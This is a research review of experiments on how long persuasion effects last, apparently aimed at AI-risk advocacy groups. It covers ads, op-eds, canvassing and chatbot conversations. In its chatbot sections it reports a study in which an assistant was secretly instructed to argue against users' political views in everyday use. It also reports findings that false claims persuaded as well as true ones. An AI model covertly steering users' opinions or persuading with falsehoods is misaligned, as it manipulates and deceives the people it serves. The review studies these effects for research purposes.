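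Hill and colleagues conclude that votes can be "rented in these elections but not bought". They give the example of Meg Whitman, who outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California. She spent much of it on summer advertising that kept her ahead until mid-September, but she fell behind once Brown began to spend, and lost clearly.

Short-lived effects can still change what people do. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with county voting results instead of survey answers, and found that advertisements from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times the effect of those from the previous 42 days. People voted on opinions that many of them would not have held a week later. Candidates know the election date, so they can advertise just before it. Timing is harder for an AI-risk group that wants a law, because a bill may wait months for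 a vote and then get one at short notice.

### Opinion pieces and new information

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found much slower fading. They recruited 3,567 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had each read one of five published opinion pieces or nothing. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on rail spending, climate change, a flat income tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street. Readers spent two to four minutes on their piece. The pieces moved opinion by 0.43 points (climate change) to 0.92 points (Wall Street) on a seven-point scale.

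In this experiment, about half the effect remained after both 10 and 30 days. The researchers did not show the articles again before the later surveys. Eighty-four per cent of participants answered the second survey and 69% answered the third. People who had read an article were about as likely to come back as people who had not, so drop-out is unlikely to explain the result.

A second experiment is relevant to briefings as well as public campaigns. The researchers emailed 32,498 journalists, academics, lobbyists, financiers and legislative staff and asked them to take part without pay. About 2,170 completed the first survey and 1,350 the second, ten days later. An article raised agreement with its author by an average of 12 points, compared with 20 points among members of the public on Mechanical Turk. Again, about half of the effect remained after ten days. Since fewer than 7% of the people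 contacted took part, and busy officials may have been the most likely to refuse, this is only modest evidence about legislative staff. But it does suggest that arguments can change political professionals' views.

Coppock and colleagues estimated that an opinion piece costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes. If only half the effect is left after a month, the cost of each lasting change is double that, or about $1 to $6. These are favourable estimates, because they assume that newspaper readers respond as strongly as people paid to read an article. Even then, the effect on the country is tiny. About 0.2% of American adults read a widely shared opinion piece, so if it persuades a tenth of them, national opinion moves by 0.02 points. (The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants and employed two of the researchers, and its scholars wrote four of the articles.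 It had agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.)

Other messages vary widely around this result. Coppock brought together 18 survey experiments, including the one on opinion pieces, and found that on average 44% of the immediate effect was left after about ten days. In individual experiments the share ranged from nothing to 99%, though the highest figure is very imprecise. He had predicted that messages would last longer if they gave people new information than if they only drew attention to something people already knew. The results bore him out:

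- 58% remained when he expected a message to last because it gave new information
- 34% remained when he expected moderate persistence
- 18% remained when he expected a message to fade because it mainly changed what people had in mind

The size of the immediate effect did not predict how much of it would last. A question about gun control that mentioned either public safety or individual rights had a strong immediate effect, which was gone ten days later. Short web videos that gave detailed economic and political arguments about the minimum wage kept 62% of their effect. Of the 18 experiments, the one with these videos is probably the closest to a test of an explanatory video about AI.

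The average may overstate how much of a message's effect lasts, though. Coppock chose many of the experiments partly because they had shown large immediate effects before, and 15 of the 18 used participants from Mechanical Turk. He ran three of them both there and on a nationally representative panel. In the experiment on free trade, 49% of the effect remained on Mechanical Turk but only 12% on the national panel. In one using statements by conservative senators, the figures were 60% and 21%. The third experiment showed little difference. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that effects may last better among Mechanical Turk participants than among the public.

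Some effects faded even less. Coppock describes an experiment by David Tewksbury and colleagues in which people read a news story either for or against regulating hog farms. The two groups differed by 24.1 points in their support for regulation immediately afterwards and by 25.2 points three weeks later. In an experiment with messages about the scientific consensus on climate change, 40% of the immediate effect remained after 26 days. But when Coppock told people what economists agreed on, only 15% of the effect on their policy views remained after ten days.

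### Climate news and animal advocacy

The effect of even factual information can fade when people keep hearing about a subject. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes* (2022), Nyhan, Porter and Wood showed Americans different kinds of articles about climate change over four surveys, the last of which 2,898 people completed. Science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate immediately afterwards, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused climate change, but the gain then faded. An opinion piece by a climate sceptic could also cancel the gain, whereas news about the parties' disagreement over climate did not.

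One of the opinion pieces that Coppock and colleagues tested was sceptical about climate change, and about half of its effect lasted a month. So if opponents of an AI safety campaign, such as AI companies, respond with articles of their own, some of the effect of those articles will probably last too.

Animal advocates have tested messages that look more like the ones AI-risk groups post online. *The Effects Of Digital Advocacy* (Polanco, 2026) reports an experiment by Faunalytics, a non-profit that does research for animal advocates. Each participant saw one piece of content, such as undercover farm footage, an animal sanctuary video, a short recipe video, a street-outreach video or a news article. Faunalytics followed up two weeks and three months later. According to its announcement of the study, most content showing animals suffering moved people emotionally, but none changed attitudes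 or behaviour across the whole sample. There was no overall effect to fade, so a retention share would be meaningless.

Some of the content backfired among people who usually side with animals. Recipe videos and similar positive material looked more promising with sympathetic viewers. If AI-risk advocacy works the same way, upsetting content could put off the people it is meant to mobilise, and a strong emotional reaction in the comments would be a poor sign of success.

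Faunalytics' previous experiment shows why subgroup results should be interpreted cautiously. It tested ten kinds of advocacy in 2022, according to Polanco's *Los efectos de la defensa de una causa en medios digitales* (2026), and none had an effect across the whole sample. In the subgroup analysis, people who already avoided meat reported eating less of it after seeing a news article or social media post, while videos of protests backfired among both meat-avoiders and meat-eaters. Faunalytics' *Planting Seeds* puts the reduction among meat-avoiders at 1.3 to 2.3 servings of animal products a week.

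Ten tactics, two groups and three outcomes give 60 possible comparisons. If no tactic had any effect, about three comparisons would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance. Two experiments have now found a backfire among allies, which makes it more credible, but neither shows that content about AI would cause one.

### Retention shares compared

The table orders the results by how much of the effect remained. "About 0%" means researchers could not detect any remaining effect.

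| Message | Source | Time since the message | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements on an issue (the one that persuaded) | Kalla and Broockman | 1 day | About 0% |
| Television advertisements in lower-level races | Hill and colleagues | More than 5 days | About 0% |
| Television advertisements for the Texas governor | Gerber and colleagues | The following week | About 0% |
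| Gun-control question with a changed emphasis | Coppock | 10 days | About 0% |
| Television advertisements for president | Hill and colleagues | 42 days | 5–10% |
| Economists' shared views | Coppock | 10 days | 15% |
| Scientific consensus on climate change | Climate-consensus experiment | 26 days | 40% |
| Average of 18 survey experiments | Coppock | 10 days | 44% |
| Opinion pieces, political professionals | Coppock and colleagues | 10 days | About 50% |
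| Opinion pieces, public | Coppock and colleagues | 30 days | 50% |
| Web videos on the minimum wage | Coppock | 10 days | 62% |
| News stories on hog farms | Tewksbury and colleagues | 3 weeks | 105% |

A share above 100% means that the difference between the groups grew slightly. It may well be chance.

Most of the entries at the top of the table are television advertisements, and most at the bottom are written arguments. The time between measurements varies, but that can't explain the pattern, since some advertisements lost more of their effect in a day than opinion pieces did in a month.

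### Why some effects last and others do not

The obvious explanation for the fading is that people forget. Hill and colleagues distinguish two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge a message as they hear it, adjust their overall view and store the result, so the new opinion can outlive any memory of the message. On most political subjects, most people instead make up an answer when asked, using whatever comes to mind. An advertisement comes to mind easily soon after they see it, but not a week later.

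If this is right, effects should last longer among people who think hard about what they hear. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment on urban growth by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in which most of the effect had disappeared after 21 days, except among the few participants who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking. Research on misinformation has produced similar findings. *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* (Cant, 2026) describes five studies of "inoculation", which prepares people to resist false claims, and reports that memory was the main reason the protection lasted.

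But people can remember a message and still lose the opinion it gave them, as Kalla and Broockman's viewers apparently did. Coppock suggests this happens because people give a new argument too much weight just after they read it. Over the next few days that weight falls to a more normal level, but they still remember the argument. This would explain why the opinion pieces lost half their effect in ten days and then almost nothing in the next 20, and why a message that adds no new argument can fade completely. If Coppock is right, giving people a reason they hadn't considered should have a more lasting effect than reminding them that they are worried.

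Opposing messages may also make effects fade. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* cites the objection that testing one argument alone is unrealistic, because citizens usually hear competing ones. Nyhan, Porter and Wood showed that a sceptical article can undo the effect of science coverage. But opposing messages don't easily explain the television results. Hill and colleagues measured each candidate's advertising minus the opponent's, which already accounts for opposing advertisements. They also found the fastest fading in lower-level races, which had far less advertising overall. Opposition probably speeds up fading on subjects where it is strong, but the effects of advertisements fade without it too.

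The novelty of an issue seems to affect how much people's opinions change at first more than how long the change lasts. The hog-farm result suggests that opinions on an unfamiliar subject can last, perhaps because people rarely hear anything else about it. But in lower-level elections, which are also less familiar than presidential ones, the effects were larger and faded faster. In two experiments on the same subject, the enlargement of the European Union, the content of the message seems to have mattered more than the novelty of the subject. In the first, by Claes de Vreese, news about politicians' tactics raised cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and only 0.02 points remained a week later. In the second, by Sophie Lecheler and de Vreese, an article about economic benefits raised support for admitting Bulgaria and Romania by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.81 points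 remained after two weeks.

*Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* shows that what people have heard before an experiment can change its result. Many Americans were already worried about AI by autumn 2026, so an experiment can't make them much more worried. A weak result from a new video therefore doesn't prove that earlier videos had no effect.

The remaining difference is that participants in a survey experiment have to look at the message, while television viewers can leave the room. In a study that Coppock and colleagues discuss, Jennifer Jerit and colleagues tested newspaper articles both in a laboratory and in ordinary life. The articles had large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory, but in ordinary life only one of 17 outcomes, an attitude, changed significantly.

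When some people miss a message, its average effect is smaller, but that alone doesn't make the effect fade faster. Suppose a video moves the people who watch it by 10 points, and 5 points remain after a month. If only a fifth of the intended audience watches, the average effect across that audience is 2 points at first and 1 point after a month, so half still remains. Outside a study, the effect fades faster only if the people who see the message pay less attention to it, or are more forgetful, than study participants. Less attention seems likely, because sitting through an advertisement takes almost no effort, while reading an article for three minutes takes some.

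A trial on American college campuses supports the view that attention matters. Faunalytics' *How Does Video Outreach Impact Pork Consumption* reports that over 3,000 people took part, some of whom watched a video about pig farming on a tablet or virtual-reality headset. The viewers had more negative attitudes to pork than the comparison group, both immediately afterwards and a month later. They also ate slightly less pork. Animal Equality, which supplied the videos and helped to run the study, had an interest in a good result. Still, the trial suggests that the effect of a video need not fade as fast as that of a television advertisement. Someone who chooses a long episode about AI on a favourite channel probably watches it more like these students than like someone sitting through a commercial break. The effect may therefore last longer than the television experiments imply, at least if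 the episode gives viewers an argument they have not heard before.

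## Whether repetition or conversation makes a change of mind last

If the effect of a message fades within weeks, an advocacy group can repeat the message or try something that might have a more lasting effect, such as a conversation. Repetition slows the fading for a few weeks, but experiments have not shown that the effects of repeated messages add up. Conversations have had small effects that researchers could still detect months later, but it is less clear that talking made them last.

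### Repeating a message

*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* (2025) reports a direct test with 2,588 people, who answered five surveys about climate change. Some received one persuasive message and others three, spaced either two days or a week apart. The researchers followed them for up to ten weeks after the first message. One week after treatment, 32% of the effect remained among people who had received one message and 83% among those who had received three. After eight weeks, the advantage of repetition had disappeared, and only 6 to 8% of participants were still persuaded.

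Three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but their effect took longer to fade. If a single message raised support for a policy by 10 points, then on these results three messages would also raise it by about 10 points, but a week later about 8 points would remain instead of 3. Each new message seems mostly to restore the effect of the one before. Repetition is therefore much more useful to a group that expects a vote within a fortnight but doesn't know the exact day than to one that hopes a year of monthly videos will build up a large change of opinion.

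An older Dutch experiment gives more support to repetition. In *Watching the News Over … and Over Again* (Communication Currents, 2015), Sophie Lecheler and colleagues describe showing people a positive or negative news article about care for the elderly. Some participants read only that article, while others read three more with the same slant, after one day, one week and two weeks. Six weeks after the start, the single article no longer had any effect, but the effect of the repeated articles was still detectable. Repetition also strengthened the effect, but only when the articles were negative.

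Part of that advantage may come from timing. At the six-week survey, people in the repeated group had read their last article four weeks earlier, and the others six weeks earlier. At the two-week survey, the repeated group had only just received its last article. If each article only restored the original effect, the results would look much the same. The Dutch result also doesn't contradict the climate panel, where repetition might still have had some advantage after four weeks.

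The gap between messages can matter too. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* describes a field experiment that randomly assigned households to receive moral appeals to save electricity at peak hours. The appeals became less effective with repetition, but recovered their original strength after a long enough break. Repetition may also put some people off. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises research in which people who distrusted scientific authority found repeated climate messages more tiring to read and became less likely to support climate policies, while repetition raised support among people who trusted it.

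### How many people a test of accumulation needs

Few experiments have tested whether the effects of repeated exposure add up, mainly because such a test needs a very large sample. A team of American political scientists found this when studying partisan news. In their first experiment, which began with 7,385 people, participants read an article about legalising marijuana from Fox News or MSNBC, or an article about grocery shopping. The Fox News article moved opinion by 0.13 standard deviations at first and by 0.21 two weeks later, but the difference between these estimates was well within the margin of error. The MSNBC article had no detectable effect.

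The team then ran two experiments on support for breaking up large technology companies. An MSNBC video raised the number of companies that people wanted to break up by an average of 0.49, and the increase was still 0.23 a week later. The effect of a Fox News article disappeared within the week. Some effects of partisan news therefore last at least a week, though only about half of those who watched a video answered the second survey.

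To test whether the effects of repeated exposure add up, the team assigned some people in the first experiment an article in each of two consecutive weeks. Each week had three possible articles, which made nine combinations, and no combination had more than 148 people. With groups this small, the effect of two Fox News articles could have been anything from about −5 to almost 6 times the effect of one.

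The difficulty is that a test of accumulation compares people who have seen two messages with people who have seen one. It therefore has to detect only what the second message adds. For a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, at the usual 5% threshold, if

people per group ≈ 3.92 ÷ d²

| What the second message adds | People needed in each group |
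|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,450 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

The marijuana experiment lost 39% of its participants over three surveys. At that rate, a researcher who needs 9,800 people per group to answer the final survey has to recruit about 16,000 per group.

The political scientists calculated that they would need 12,146 people for the simplest version of their own test and 36,439 for the version with all nine combinations. Both figures assume that a second Fox News article has as much effect as the first. If it has half as much, both samples must be four times as large, which means nearly 49,000 people for the simplest version. They concluded that such an experiment was beyond the means of most researchers.

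The lack of evidence that effects accumulate with repetition is therefore weak evidence that they don't. The climate panel divided 2,588 people among several groups, so it could easily have missed a small gain from the second and third messages. A smaller study could compare one exposure with ten. If every exposure after the first added one point, the difference would be 9 points, and about 480 people per group would be enough to detect it. The main difficulty would be keeping them in the study through all ten exposures.

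### Conversations on the doorstep

The best evidence that a single contact can have a lasting effect comes from door-to-door canvassing. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla report an experiment in Miami in which 56 canvassers talked to voters about prejudice against transgender people. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. In all, 501 people came to the door.

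The canvassers followed a script that took about ten minutes. They asked each voter for their views on a law against discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

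Voters' feelings towards transgender people improved by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", and three months later they were still more accepting than the comparison group. The effect on support for the law is less certain. It appeared only at six weeks, after two earlier surveys, when the researchers began to define "transgender" in the question. They had suspected that many people in the comparison group did not know the term, and had registered the change in advance. An advertisement attacking the law then lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them remained. The conversation's effect was still present at three months, when the advertisement's had gone.

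*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three larger follow-up field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. The experiments varied what the canvassers did, so they show more clearly which parts of the conversation mattered.

| What canvassers did | Subject | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
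| Exchanged personal stories and gave arguments | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.08 |
| Gave the arguments only | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Exchanged stories, showed a video story and gave arguments | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| Showed the video story and gave arguments | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| Exchanged stories and gave arguments by telephone | Transgender people | 0.04 |

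The effects are about half the size of the Miami result or smaller. The head of CeSIA appears to have used the 0.08 from the immigration experiment to argue that one conversation is not enough. But that effect lasted. Support for policies that favour immigrants was 0.11 standard deviations higher after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after about four and a half months. This was around the 2018 midterm elections, when President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants. On average, voters strongly supported 33% of the policies after the full conversation, compared with 29% in the comparison group.

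The version with only arguments had no measurable effect. It was also shorter, at 5 minutes rather than 11, so the lost time may have mattered as well as the missing stories. Time is probably not the main reason, because in the next experiment the version with only a video story worked about as well as the longer one, though it took about three minutes less. Kalla and Broockman later tried to separate the effects of different kinds of story in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023). Their evidence supports "perspective-getting", in which people hear about someone else's experience.

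An AI-risk group should be careful about copying this method. All these conversations were about prejudice against a group of people, and voters may resist argument on that subject because they don't want to admit to being wrong or unkind. Few people have that kind of stake in how governments test AI systems, and written arguments on less personal subjects, such as rail spending, have changed minds. A canvasser also has no obvious person's story to tell about a catastrophe that has not happened. Stories about people AI has already harmed are easier to find, but they might raise concern about those harms without raising concern about extinction.

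### Chatbots as persuaders

AI chatbots have made persuasion through dialogue much cheaper to study because they can hold thousands of conversations at once. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42% of the immediate effect.

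That retention share is no better than the 50% left after a month in the experiment with newspaper opinion pieces. Conversation did have a larger initial effect. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, a difference of about 3 points. Even this advantage may depend on the setting. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which in-depth conversations with a chatbot worked no better than a single basic argument.

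Much less of the effect remained in a newer study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, and found that the AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

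The longer interval could explain most of the difference between the two studies. Half of the participants in the newer study had waited ten months or more, compared with one month in the older one. The power curve that Hill and colleagues used for television advertisements flattens over time. If 39% of an effect remains after 30 days, a curve of that shape would leave 21% after 300 days, or 2.7 of the original 12.9 points. The newer study measured 1.9 points, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, so both results could lie on the same curve. If the effect instead lost the same proportion every day, less than 0.01% would remain after 300 days.

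This comparison is rough because the two studies were designed differently. The 2026 study used ten issues, which the debaters chose because they expected to argue them well, and instructed the AI systems to supply a lot of information. The 2025 study used hundreds of issues and eight strategies. Many people in the 2026 study also took part in several sessions. Any of these differences could have changed how much of the effect lasted. Only a study that surveyed the same people after one month and again after ten months could separate these differences from the effect of time.

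The effects of canvassing seem to fade far more slowly than those of chatbots, but Kalla and Broockman sent their first survey four days after the conversations about immigration, so they would have missed any rapid fading before then. On the chatbot curve, about 46% of the effect present after one week would remain after four and a half months. If the canvassers' effect of 0.11 standard deviations faded by the same proportion, 0.05 would remain. Kalla and Broockman measured 0.08, with a margin of error of nearly 0.06 either way, so their result doesn't show that the effects of doorstep conversations last longer than those of conversations with a chatbot.

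Changes in behaviour may be harder to sustain than changes in opinion. In another part of the 2026 study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither conversation had a detectable effect. An AI-risk group that uses a persuasive conversation to get a signature or a donation should therefore ask for it straight away.

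In the 2026 study, the number of factual claims in a conversation with a chatbot strongly predicted how much it changed opinions, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A group that copied this approach without checking its chatbot's claims could persuade many people with errors, which opponents could then expose.

### Eight weeks of persuasion in passing

All the chatbot studies described so far paid people to discuss a chosen issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot raises an issue during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular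 government payment to everyone. It brought up the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the experiment, some participants who had used the normal assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect of the covert arguments was equivalent to 1 percentage point and the effect of the open conversation to 21.

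The comparison overstates the open conversation's advantage, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. If that effect fades as much as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations did, about 0.14 standard deviations will remain after a month, which is still four times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

Low exposure explains part of the difference. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged them to talk about economics, but 40% still never heard about basic income from the assistant. Even among people who did hear its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The passages that mentioned basic income totalled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a conversation about the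 subject.

In the experiment, seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign that one accumulated over time. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the subject later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views did not change more. The effect seemed larger among people who had discussed a relevant subject in the day before the final survey than among those who had done so at some point in the previous week. This is consistent with the effect fading quickly, but the researchers did not control who had a recent conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

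Velez and colleagues studied whether AI companies could secretly influence voters, not how to run an open campaign, but their result still matters to groups that pay for brief mentions of AI risk in videos about other topics. If such mentions work like the covert remarks, a year of them may achieve less than one episode devoted to AI risk. Sponsored messages do have the advantage that every viewer who doesn't skip them hears them.

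### Does active thinking make attitudes last?

Many psychologists would expect a conversation to have a more lasting effect than repetition. In both Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Hill and colleagues' account of forgetting, opinions last longer when people think hard about a message. A conversation should encourage this careful thinking, or "active processing", because people have to answer objections and put their thoughts into words.

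*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, applied this idea to legal markets in human kidneys. Most of the 632 participants had three short exchanges with a chatbot that argued for such markets, and the others wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. All rated their support on a nine-point scale before and after, and the researchers surveyed them again after 1, 7 and 18 weeks.

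Support rose by just over half a point immediately after the chatbot conversations. It was still significantly higher than the comparison group's after one week, but not after seven or 18 weeks. Sheen still concludes that the change lasted, because people who had talked to the chatbot were more favourable at 18 weeks than at the start. Among those who answered the last survey, the chatbot group's average rose from 3.95 to 4.27, while the comparison group's fell from 3.61 to 3.57. The difference between these changes is 0.36 points, with an uncertainty range of about −0.1 to 0.85, so the result is compatible with no lasting effect and with an effect that had not faded at all.

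The thesis also reports that only arguments told as stories still had a significant effect after seven weeks. This is weak support for the canvassers' method, because the other styles of argument did almost as well and the differences between styles were not significant. In a second experiment, people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds more, but remembering the arguments accurately made no difference. The vivid memory may have helped the new attitude last, or people may remember a conversation more vividly because it persuaded them.

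Even a clear lasting effect in Sheen's experiments would not have shown that active thinking caused it, because no participants simply read the chatbot's arguments. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) includes that kind of comparison, although it studies telling true claims from false ones, not opinions. Participants in the United States, India and Singapore got help from a chatbot, a fixed text or a set of links. A week later, the chatbot's benefit had tended to fade, while the results for the text and the links had barely changed. The decline was of borderline statistical significance, but if anything it is evidence against the theory.

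*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Conversations in which an AI encouraged people to reflect made them more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the average effect was the same two weeks later. However, the study had 400 participants, too few to rule out that about half of the effect had faded. People's general attitude to their own beliefs may also be more stable than their opinion about a policy.

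The contest between AI systems and people also tested the theory, though it wasn't designed to. The AI systems replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. People talking to an AI therefore probably had less chance to question each claim, so if the theory were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems retained at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders did. The canvassing experiments also cast some doubt on the theory. A month later, voters who had watched a stranger's story had changed their views about as much as voters who had also told their own. However, canvassers always ended by asking voters to reflect on whether they had changed their minds, and Kalla and Broockman did not test the conversations without that step.

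A message's effect can also last several weeks without conversation. *Testing the durability of persuasion from moral appeals about renewable energy* describes an experiment with 4,488 participants that used animated videos. Some versions explicitly called the move away from fossil fuels a matter of right and wrong, because earlier research suggested that moral convictions are more stable than other opinions. The moral claims made no clear difference, but much of the effect of every version remained after three weeks. An AI-risk group with a good explanatory video therefore has little reason to replace it with a chatbot just to make the effect last longer.

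## How AI-risk messages affect different audiences

Messages about AI risk raise people's estimates of the danger immediately afterwards, usually by a few percentage points. How long the change lasts is unknown, because none of the main studies surveyed participants again later. Advocates argue more about which risks to mention than about how long the effect lasts. In tests so far, messages about extinction have changed what people believe about extinction, but messages about jobs, children or the environment seem to do more to make people willing to act.

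### Articles, videos and written arguments

In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, showed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands one article or video each about extinction from AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% afterward, and videos worked better than articles.

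In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. One of the bluntest, a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that called for shutting down AI development, raised estimates of the risk the most, by an average of 11 points. Another Time article and one from Fox News raised them by only about 4 points. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length, speaker and argument, and only 50 people saw each one. The share of people who became more aware of the risk ranged from about 30% to 52% across the items. With groups this small, the margin of error on that 22-point difference is about 19 points, and the best and worst of seven items will differ a good deal by chance alone.

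Neither study had a comparison group, so some of the rise may come from asking people about AI twice. The measure of awareness was also biased upward, because it counted everyone who moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction but treated people who moved it down as unchanged. Random changes in the answers could therefore only raise the score. The audience's initial awareness has also risen. Before seeing any material, 6.9% of participants in the first study named AI as a possible cause of extinction. Four months later the figure was 12.3%, probably because of news coverage.

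*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an AI Impacts report on a survey of about 570 Americans, shows how unstable estimates of AI risk can be. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or largely disempower humanity, read one argument that it might, and then estimated the chance again. In the survey's first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, even though many of them said they found the argument fairly compelling.

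In the main round of 500 people, the researchers left out the counterarguments. 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. If people were equally likely to move either way, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. The two rounds used different people at different times, so this is not a randomised comparison, but the reversal between them is too large to put down to chance. An AI-risk group should therefore expect a message to do worse in a debate, or under a critical comment, than it does alone.

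AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but AI Impacts found that its results overall were much like those of the real arguments. This suggests that part of any before-and-after change has little to do with what the message says.

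The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates use it often. It told participants that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". But the participants' average estimate was 24% and their median 11%, so for many of them the experts' figure was reassuring. One reader of the survey suggested that the number had simply pulled people's answers towards it. A campaign should find out what its audience already believes before it quotes an expert's estimate.

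### Headlines tested against a comparison group

The best-designed experiments on extinction messages are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a comparison group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

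The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. A few headlines can therefore raise the perceived danger, but the effect is small enough that a change of scale can make it undetectable.

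### A talk at Harvard

A talk gives an advocate much more time than a headline. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and another 13 answering the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the views that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees reported before and after the event.

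The attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees gave the same answer both times. The median rose more because attendees chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers took the midpoint of each. The median therefore moves in steps of 20 points in this part of the scale, and a few people crossing the line at 60% can shift it by that much.

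The talk had the most effect on people who knew least about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more attendee had heard nothing before.) The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved further. Guessing does not explain it either, since guesses would have gone down as well as up. But newcomers may also feel more pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard argue his case, and without a comparison group nobody can separate that pressure from persuasion. The numbers are also small, and the apparent reversal among experts rests on two people.

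These newcomers were also unusual in that they had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction. Even before the talk, 93% of all 89 attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Agreement at the event had little room to rise, and it reached 96% after the talk. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. Strength of agreement is therefore a more useful measure for an audience that already agrees.

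### The missing follow-up

The Observatory, AI Impacts, Hoes and Gilardi, and Kestin and Soares did not follow up with participants after they had answered the questions that came after the message. The Observatory noted in its first study that about half of such effects had lasted in earlier research. Applying that figure to AI risk is a guess, since the share that lasted on other subjects ranges from none to about 100%.

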